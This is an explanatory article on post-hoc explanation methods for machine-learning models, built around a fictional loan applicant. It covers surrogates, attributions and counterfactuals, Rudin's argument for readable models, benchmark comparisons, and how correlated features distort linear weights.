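# Post-hoc explanation methods for machine-learning models: when and why an explainer is needed

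## What is a post-hoc explainer?

A post-hoc explainer is a procedure, or sometimes a second model, that people apply to a trained machine-learning model to find out why it gives its outputs. It leaves the model unchanged and produces something a person can read, such as a list of the inputs that most influenced an output or a short set of rules that imitates the model. "Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and the term distinguishes this approach from building a model that is simple enough to read in the first place.

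Some researchers distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability", while others use the two words interchangeably, as Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing explanation methods. Zhong defines post-hoc interpretability broadly, as the capacity to derive information about a trained model or its behaviour with an additional analytic method. This definition does not require the model to be opaque, and Zhong adds that a post-hoc method may be useful even when the model's internal structure is visible.

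### A loan application

Lending is a convenient example because people who are refused a loan usually want a reason. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released a dataset of anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured by the customer's house. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *HELOC*, applicants asked for between $5,000 and $150,000, and the task is to predict from their credit reports whether they will repay within two years. The dataset has 23 predictors, according to *Heloc credits*, an online chapter about it.

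Suppose a bank trains a model on records of this kind, and Nora, a fictional applicant, asks the bank for a $40,000 loan. The model receives facts about her, called features: the average age of her accounts, the number of her late payments, and her debt ratio (the share of her available credit that she already uses). The model is a function that turns these features into an output, here an estimated probability that she will repay. During training, an algorithm goes through thousands of past applications with known outcomes and adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model's estimates are close to those outcomes. The parameters stay fixed after training. The model outputs 0.64 for Nora, and the bank turns her down because it approves only applicants who score above 0.70.

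Nora cannot tell from the figure of 0.64 whether late payments or young accounts hurt her application, or what she would have to change. Explainers can provide this information in several forms. An attribution is a number stating how much one feature contributed to the output, for instance that her late payments lowered the estimate by 0.09. A counterfactual explanation is an altered application, usually as close as possible to the real one, for which the decision differs, such as Nora's application with a debt ratio of 30% instead of 55%. A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complex one, either for applications similar to hers or for all applications.

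### Black boxes and white boxes

How much the bank could tell Nora without an explainer depends on its model. A black-box model is one whose computation people cannot see or cannot follow, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes between the two. If the bank trained a neural network itself, its engineers can print out every parameter, but this will help them little because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications (Molnar, *Methods Overview*). A score that the bank buys from a vendor may rest on simple arithmetic that the vendor keeps secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Disclosure would end a vendor's secrecy, but it would not make a neural network easier to follow.

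A white-box model is one whose parameters and steps a person can inspect in full. Examples include linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and decision trees, which put each case through a sequence of simple tests. White-box models are common in credit. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a technical report in which FICO gives interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression, a relative of the linear model that outputs a probability.

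Explainers also differ in the access they need. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind an IBM software toolkit, separates explainers that generally need only a model's predictions from those that need access to its internals. Researchers call an explainer "model-agnostic" if it needs only inputs and outputs, since it then works on any kind of model. If a vendor keeps its scoring model secret, a bank can use only a model-agnostic explainer, and only if the vendor lets the bank query the model.

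### Transparency, and the alternative to it

A person may be able to inspect a model without understanding it. Lipton therefore divides transparency into three properties, which a model can have separately.

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. In practice, this means they can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan officer could do this for Nora with a tree of five questions. Lipton observes that large trees complicate the test, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path any one case takes. An officer might easily trace Nora's path through a dozen questions but have no grasp of the thousands of branches her case never reached.

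A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive meaning. The input "number of late payments" meets this requirement. A weighted combination of twenty credit-file entries, which a statistical procedure computes before the model receives any data, probably does not. Lipton states that the requirement disqualifies some models with highly engineered or anonymous features.

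Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. In 2016, Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The property matters to engineers who must retrain the bank's model every month on fresh data, but it doesn't help Nora. Because a model can have one of the three properties without the others, Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks.

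Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which addresses the question "what else can the model tell me?" He compares the latter to an adviser's answer when a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone is not much help, even from a good adviser, because the student cannot combine it with what she already knows. A few words of comment would help, and they need not describe how the adviser's brain works. People are interpretable only in this sense, since the way they reach a decision may be different from the way they explain it.

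Post-hoc explanations can mislead, just as people's explanations of their own decisions can. Lipton points to evidence that admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when this disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune an explainer until its audience is satisfied could unintentionally produce similar explanations.

The border between the two approaches is also blurry. *Methods Overview* gives the example of a linear model, where a person can multiply each of an applicant's features by its weight and subtract from each product its average over the data, all by hand. The results are Shapley values, a type of attribution that the literature normally classifies as post-hoc explanation.

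### Predictive and descriptive accuracy

An explanation of Nora's refusal can go wrong in two places, which Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Interpretable machine learning*. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, which analysts usually check on cases kept out of training. Descriptive accuracy, which many other writers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how correctly an explanation reports what the model has learned.

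Suppose a clerical error in the bank's records led the model to lower the score of everyone who applied through one branch. An explainer that attributes Nora's low score to the branch has high descriptive accuracy, even though the model is wrong about borrowers. An explainer that attributes it to her late payments would sound sensible to a banker but be false. Intuition about lending is therefore a poor way to judge an explanation, since an accurate one may seem odd when the model itself is odd.

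Post-hoc methods can raise only descriptive accuracy. The explainer runs after training and doesn't change the model's scores, so predictive accuracy stays the same. Building a simpler model instead also raises descriptive accuracy, but Murdoch and colleagues warn that it may reduce predictive accuracy on complex data.

People can act on what they learn from an explainer. Murdoch and colleagues mention an image classifier for huskies and wolves that, on inspection, had only learned to detect snow. They also describe a method that traces predictions back to training examples. Researchers used it to find mislabelled examples, corrected the labels, and got better accuracy on test data. But the improvement in such a case comes from correcting the data. The bank would have to train a new model on the corrected records, and that model would need its own explanation.

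Descriptive accuracy is also much harder to measure than predictive accuracy. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but there is no comparable record of what a network has learned. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often just show a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. As a partial remedy, they suggest generating data from a simple known process, training a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and checking whether the explainer recovers the process. They also require relevancy, which means that even an accurate explanation fails if it doesn't give a particular audience some insight into the problem it cares about.

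### Scope and timing

A local explanation concerns the model's output for one input, and a global explanation concerns its behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Arya and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a bank. A rejected applicant wants to know what he could change to get a different decision, so he needs a local explanation. A bank executive needs a global one, because she cares less about individual applicants than about whether the model's recommendations generally rest on justifiable factors.

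Explainers also differ in when they produce an explanation. An on-demand explainer answers a particular question when somebody asks it, as Nora might on the telephone. If she asks another, the analysis has to run again, and Zhong builds this loop into the framework. A summarising explainer describes the model's general behaviour in a fixed form before anyone has asked anything, for example in a chart in the model's documentation that plots estimated repayment against debt ratio. Local explanations often come on demand and global ones often come as summaries, but not always. For example, an auditor who asks during an inspection how the model treats people with short credit histories wants an on-demand answer about a whole group.

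### From rule extraction to general-purpose explainers

Some medical expert systems of the 1970s could report which of their hand-written rules led to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no hand-written rules, and by the early 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes "decompositional" methods, which use the network's internal links, from "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box and learn rules only from its inputs and outputs.

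The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in the mid-1990s. TREPAN grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network. It first labels the training examples with the network's own answers, right or wrong, and then looks for tests that separate the classes. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN avoids this by making up new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and asking the network to classify them, so that in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. To decide where to grow next, it scores each node *n* by

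reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes to keep them readable.

They tried the method on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
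|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitated a network predicted better than the trees that learned from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. The imitating trees disagreed with the network on 4% to 14% of test cases, and in those cases they give a wrong account of what the network did. Even a tree that always agreed with the network might not explain it correctly because, as Rudin argues, an imitation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features.

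Craven and Shavlik remarked that TREPAN needed only the network's answers, so it could be applied to other opaque systems. Two decades later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* that explainers should be designed to work on any model. They introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around a single prediction. They did not try to imitate the whole model because they considered it a challenge to explain complex models in a way that is both faithful everywhere and readable. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a complex model needs a simpler "explanation model" beside it, whereas a simple model is its own best explanation. They introduced SHAP, which computes attributions with a formula from game theory, and showed that six existing methods shared one mathematical form.

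Post-hoc explanation has since become the usual response to opaque models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which criticizes the approach, calls it the dominant paradigm. The paper argues that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs and come from a separate mechanism "with no formal connection to the original model". This describes some surrogates fairly but is too strong for counterfactual explanations, which the bank can check by running the altered application through the model and looking at the decision.

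## Why explain a model after training instead of building a readable one?

If the bank had scored Nora with a small decision tree, her loan officer could have read the reasons for the refusal directly from the tree. Using an explainer adds a step that can introduce errors. Organisations still use opaque models with explainers, either because they expect an opaque model to predict better or because they cannot choose the model.

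### Three freedoms

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who invented LIME, made the general case for explaining a model after training in a workshop paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argued that requiring a model to be readable makes it less accurate and less useful. Separating the explanation from the model lets developers freely choose the model, the form of the explanation, and the terms it uses.

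Explaining a model after training lets developers use whichever model predicts best. The paper's example is deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. A language has too many words for a short list of rules to cover, and words change each other's meaning, as "not" does in "This is not bad."

People want different things from an explanation. Developers who choose a readable model also choose the form of its explanations, since a tree gives paths and a linear model gives weights. They must also set the level of detail in advance, for example by capping the number of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. With a separate explainer, the bank could give Nora a counterfactual and its statisticians a table of attributions, both from the same model.

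An explanation can use different terms from the model's own inputs. Many text models take word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and even a linear model is unreadable if its inputs are embeddings. An explainer can instead delete words from the sentence, record how the output changes, and report the result in terms of those words. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for "This is not bad." with two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings, and could draw the same kind of bar chart for both. In the network's chart, "not" and "bad" each had a positive weight because only the two words together made the output positive. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise, so people can misread an explanation even when its terms are familiar.

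### Models that are already there

A bank that buys its credit-scoring model from a supplier cannot choose to make it readable. The bank is still responsible for explaining its decisions, as Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, a study of newer models that banks may well get from outside companies. Sometimes a model is unreadable only because its vendor keeps it secret. Rudin observes that COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, would apparently be readable if its vendor published it.

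To account for a past decision, the bank has to explain the model that produced it. If the bank refused Nora last month, training a readable model today would show her only what the new model would have decided. A model-agnostic explainer also lets the bank change models and keep the same display, so staff don't have to learn to read a new kind of explanation each time.

Ribeiro and colleagues also consider a designer who must choose between the current model and several candidates. These may include a rule list, a decision tree and a neural network, whose built-in explanations (if they have any) are hard to compare. Running the same explainer on all of them produces explanations in a common format. However, a difference between two explanations could come from the explainer being less faithful to one of the models.

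The paper concedes that a readable model may be better where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, or where a model with a few carefully engineered features is as accurate as a black box. Much of the disagreement with Rudin is about how often such a model is that accurate.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks a readable model can be as accurate as a black box in most high-stakes applications. She also argues that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would itself be a readable model with the same outputs, so it could replace the original. If a model is too complicated to read, then any readable explanation of it must be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives the explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong about their own case.

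Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. The linear model could therefore depend on race even if COMPAS never uses it.

An explainer also leaves the original model as complex as it was and gives staff a second model to troubleshoot. COMPAS, for example, needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

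Rudin claims that on tables with meaningful features, complex classifiers are often no more accurate than simple ones once analysts have prepared the data well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In 2018, FICO ran a competition on home-equity credit data in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a score for each feature, taken from a curve. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

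If a readable model is just as accurate, a bank that uses a black box with an explainer accepts the explainer's errors for no gain in accuracy. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The claim about fidelity applies only to explanations that are supposed to reproduce the whole model. A counterfactual leaves out nearly everything about the model without being false. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, including that they don't help a decision-maker weigh facts from outside the database. There are stronger reasons to doubt some explainers, including theorems covered in a later section. But an imperfect explanation might still be acceptable if the model is much better, so Rudin's argument needs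 the claim about accuracy.

### The Rashomon set

Why should an accurate readable model exist at all? Rudin's answer is that many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

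R(F, f*, ε) = { f ∈ F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here F is the class of models being considered, f* is the best of them, L is the loss (a measure of error on the training data), and ε is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. If the bank's best model misclassifies 25% of past applicants and the bank tolerates one more percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 26%.

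In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr worked out conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simpler model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the reasoning in geometric form. It assumes that every function in a complicated class has a function from a simple class within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set is pictured as a region, any ball of radius δ that fits inside it, centred on a complicated function, must then contain a simple function. If the region has room for four such balls with their centres at least 2δ apart, at least four simple models are about as accurate as the best complicated one. A bigger region holds more.

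In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) writes that many models tend to predict about equally well when outcomes are noisy. Of two applicants with identical credit records, one may repay and the other default, so no model can predict repayment perfectly. Noise also makes complicated models generalise worse, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO and wrote a comment on Breiman's article. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 features performed the same on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

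The argument's weak point is its assumption that simple functions come close to complicated ones, which may hold for one dataset and fail for another. "Simple" is also meant mathematically. A polynomial of lower degree is simpler than one of higher degree, but a person may be unable to follow either if it has hundreds of features. Proving that a good readable model exists doesn't produce the model, and finding the best short rule list is computationally hard in general, although Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

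The Rashomon effect also limits how much a readable model can help someone like Nora. Models in the set may base their predictions on different features, so a readable one could replace the bank's black box but might refuse her for other reasons. It would therefore not reliably explain why the black box refused her.

### What recent benchmarks found

The *TabArena* benchmark compares methods on 51 tables and ranks them by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. According to the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method that leads another by 400 points should beat it about 91% of the time. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so the benchmark also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. If a linear model has an error of 0.20 on a table where the best method has 0.14, its improvability is 30%.

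Linear models did poorly in the original results of *TabArena* (2025). With tuning and ensembling (averaging several fitted versions), they had an Elo of 919 and an improvability of 30.6%. LightGBM, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, reached 1,532 and 8.3%. A neural network called RealMLP reached 1,569 and 6.4%. Based on the Elo ratings, LightGBM should beat a linear model on about 97 of 100 tables.

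A newer and larger benchmark, BeyondArena, makes it possible to separate classification, where the model predicts a category, from regression, where it predicts a quantity. It also includes tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that their developers train in advance on a great many tables, most of them synthetic. A bank would give such a network its past applications together with a new one, and the network would predict the outcome without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published results for 41 methods on 98 classification and 44 regression tables, including these:

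| Method | Elo, classification | Improvability, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 31.0% | 793 | 24.5% |
| Random forest | 962 | 27.6% | 924 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,143 | 21.6% | 1,170 | 7.9% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,206 | 19.7% | 1,274 | 6.2% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 9.7% | 1,498 | 3.5% |

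The first four methods were tuned and ensembled, while the foundation model ran with its default settings. LightGBM leads linear models by about 190 points in classification and by almost twice that in regression. In classification, linear models score about the same as random forests, which average the votes of many trees and are also black boxes.

Performance varied a lot between tables, which the averages don't show. Among the 41 methods, linear models had a mean rank of 29.4 in classification and random forests 28.9, but their harmonic mean ranks, which give more weight to top finishes, were 16.6 and 22.0. Linear models must have done very well on some tables and very badly on others, which fits the idea that the assumption behind Rudin's argument holds only for some data.

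Credit data are closer to Nora's case. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Pure guessing scores 0.5. The best method was TabPFN-3, a foundation model, with 0.764, and the best conventional one was CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, with 0.750. In further experiments, without tuning, they shrank some of the datasets or removed defaulters from them, and included logistic regression in the comparison:

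| Setting | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers (9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (6 datasets) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With only 750 borrowers, the boosted trees did barely better than logistic regression, and they did worse when defaults were very rare. On large datasets with many defaults, logistic regression, the readable model, misranked about five more pairs of borrowers per hundred than CatBoost did. TabPFN-3 performed best in every setting.

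Linear models also did worse on regression. The task was to predict what share of a defaulted loan the bank would lose. R² measures the share of the variation in those losses that a model accounts for. With 130 loans, linear regression scored an R² of 0.169, CatBoost 0.325 and TabPFN-3 0.449. With more data, linear regression rose to roughly 0.44 at best, compared with about 0.55 for CatBoost and 0.58 for TabPFN-3.

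Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate most accurately, which matters to banks. Its predicted rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate on average across the 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14, by 1.4 points on average, and CatBoost overestimated it by 1.3. Banks can correct such a bias in a separate calibration step, but without that step TabPFN-3 would understate the risk of the whole loan portfolio.

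Rudin could reply that these benchmarks test the wrong readable models. In the 2025 essay, Rudin calls linear models too simple because they force a score to rise or fall steadily with a feature such as age. An additive model lets the risk of rearrest fall with age and then level off. Rudin proposes additive models and decision trees that an algorithm has optimised as a whole. None of BeyondArena's 41 methods or the credit study's 33 is of either kind.

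*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification tables. In regression, the linear models scored lowest. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, scored highest. In classification, the scores overlapped heavily, with explainable boosting machines only slightly ahead. So at least part of the linear models' deficit in regression comes from being linear and not from being readable. The study didn't include any black boxes, however, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gap between linear models and boosted trees the better readable models close. Methods that search for small models also took much longer to train.

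The case for readable models is therefore strongest in classification with noisy outcomes and limited data, and weakest in regression if "readable" means linear. Foundation models have made that case harder to defend. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. A year later, foundation models, which are neural networks, had the best AUC in 57 of the credit study's 70 test runs on default data. Their average lead over boosted trees was consistent but small, as one would expect with noisy outcomes. They are also harder to read than the models they replace. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) contrasts their opacity with the usually clearer reasoning paths of traditional tabular models. The sensible course for the bank, close to Rudin's weaker rule, is to train a good additive model on its own records, measure the gap, and decide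 whether the gap is large enough to justify an explainer.

### Text and images

Rudin doesn't extend the argument about noise to most text and image tasks, where neural networks dominate. Whether a photograph contains a chair has a fixed answer, and a more powerful model can get closer to it. The assumption about simple functions is also implausible for images, since no short formula over individual pixels comes near a good image classifier.

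A neural network can still be made partly readable. Rudin describes image classifiers with a "prototype layer", which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it has stored. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The similarities are part of the computation, so nobody has to approximate them afterwards. But a neural network computes them, so a person who sees that it matched two throats may not know whether it matched their colour, texture or lighting.

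This choice is mostly unavailable for large language models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, which shares Rudin's low opinion of explainers, says, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." It proposes doing the consequential reasoning in a separate, inspectable probability model and using the language model to translate into and out of it. That could work for a benefits office with fixed criteria, but it would not explain why the language model itself wrote what it did.

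### Explanations in science

Scientists often use an explainer to learn about the world, and the model is only a means to that. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that this makes it less of a problem that explanations are approximate. Researchers routinely learn from simplified models that are false in detail, as long as they know roughly where the simplifications fail and test what follows from them. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". A readable model also simplifies, though it simplifies the world instead of another model, so Oh thinks it is inconsistent to accept readable models but reject explainers on principle for being approximate.

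Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained images of pancreatic tissue and applied several explainers. Their best model relied mainly on nerve structures and on alpha and delta cells, although research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The researchers then turned what they saw into measurable quantities, such as the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

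Oh has since narrowed the claim. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation do not together justify a conclusion about how a phenomenon works. Scientists establish reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes, so neither can show whether the model arrives at its predictions by the same mechanism.

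Rudin mentions, for another purpose, a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which was printed on some images to identify the type of machine. The word might predict illness well within one hospital, for instance if staff used portable machines for the sickest patients. A faithful explanation would then show that the network relied on the word, but a reader who took this as a finding about lungs would be wrong.

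Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but that these deserve attention only if they fit prior theory, agree with other evidence or can be tested. The diabetes study meets this standard because the explainer indicated what to measure, and the evidence about fat cells came from measuring tissue.

Readable models have the same limitation. Rudin's 2025 essay makes a similar point about past crimes, which predict future arrests without causing them, and recommends separate methods for causal questions. A scientist studying mechanisms therefore gains less from a readable model than a loan applicant like Nora does. The scientist can discard a misleading explanation after a failed experiment, but Nora has no experiment to run, so she needs a true account of the model used to refuse her loan.

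## Why can a readable model with many inputs still need an explainer?

Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a linear model and publishes every weight. If the model has ten features, a loan officer can recompute Nora's score with a calculator. If it has a thousand, a patient officer can still do it but probably won't understand the score any better afterwards. Lipton argues that linear models lose simulatability once they have many features. He doesn't consider linear models, rule lists or decision trees intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough example of any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

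When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they also argued that it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if the user can inspect each weight.

Weights are also easy to misread when features are correlated, and the path through a decision tree can include tests that made no difference to the result. Both problems can occur in a model with only two features, but they are harder to notice when there are hundreds.

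### Too many numbers

An explainer can shorten the list of inputs that a reader has to consider. LIME limits an explanation to K features, and "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced it, suggests that K could be as large as the user can handle. Shortening the list is easy for a linear model because its score is a sum, so a program can sort the terms and report the largest.

A short list of the largest contributions can still mislead. Suppose the bank's model has 500 features. Compared with an average applicant, Nora gains 3 points on each of ten features and loses 0.1 points on each of the other 490. She ends up 19 points below average, yet her ten largest contributions are all in her favour. An explainer could avoid this by adding up the contributions of related features, such as those about late payments, and reporting one number per group.

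People may have trouble with far fewer than 500 weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a linear model to help them. In the first experiment, some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

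price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Others had an eight-feature model that added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Half the participants with each model saw its weights and half saw only its prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the models and picked the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prediction in almost every case. Any difference in people's behavior therefore had to come from what they saw of the model.

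For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed least accurately, behind those who saw no weights, and this eight-feature group also made the largest errors in estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the second experiment.

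Readable weights also did not make people follow the model more closely. In the first experiment, participants said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were equally far from both models' predictions. On typical apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction.

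The last apartments in the test were unusual. One, which was fictitious, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,516,000, because each bathroom adds $350,000 no matter how few bedrooms there are. People who could see the bathroom weight stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, although one might expect seeing the weight to help them notice the problem.

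| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (original design) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they heard of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

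Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could work out the inflated price themselves, and they had that guess in front of them when they estimated the real price. But anchoring on such guesses cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody made them in the fourth experiment and the weights still did harm. The warning removed the effect, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

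The participants were members of the public using one model for one task, so a credit analyst who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. The researchers did benefit from seeing the weights. They designed the fictitious apartments by noticing how much an extra bathroom raises the model's predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Readable weights may therefore be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for judging one case after another. For people judging cases, the paper suggests hiding the weights until the user asks for them and flagging unusual cases automatically.

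### Correlated features

The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which the researchers suspect confused some participants. The weight compensates for what the model has already added for bedrooms and bathrooms, which also count toward the total, and doesn't mean that buyers dislike rooms. Lipton gives a similar example from medicine, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

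A feature can even have a large weight without being related to the target at all. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two sensors that record brain activity. One sensor picks up the signal of interest, *s*, together with a disturbance, *d*, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance:

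x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The task is to recover *s* from x₁ and x₂, where *s* and *d* are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Given x₁ alone, the best linear guess at *s* is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Given x₂ alone, the best guess is always 0, with an error of 1. Given both, x₁ − x₂ is exactly *s*, so the error is 0. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, which are equally large even though x₂ contains no information about *s*.

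Looking only at the largest weights would not solve the problem. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, where the task is to tell two classes apart, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁ and close to zero for x₂. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

Haufe and colleagues also derived a correction that turns the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a model with a single output, the pattern is

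a = Σw / Var(ŝ),

where w is the list of weights, ŝ is the model's output, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. In the sensor example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The output has variance 1, so nothing changes when we divide by it:

a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first sensor picks up the signal. Each entry is the covariance of one feature with the model's output, divided by the output's variance.

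The weights show that the model's output falls by one unit if x₂ rises by one unit while x₁ stays the same. The pattern shows that x₂ and the output do not vary together in the data. Haufe and colleagues show that, for models fit by ordinary least squares, one can compute the same pattern from the covariance of each feature with the target, without looking at the model.

Whether someone needs the weights or the pattern depends on what they want to do. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut without damaging a brain function. The surgeon needs to know where the signal comes from, so relying on the raw weights could lead to a disastrous mistake. An engineer who maintains the sensors needs the weights. Suppose the engineer disconnected the second sensor because its value in the pattern was zero. x₂ would then always be 0, and the model would output s + d. Its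 error would rise from 0 to 1, no better than guessing 0 every time.

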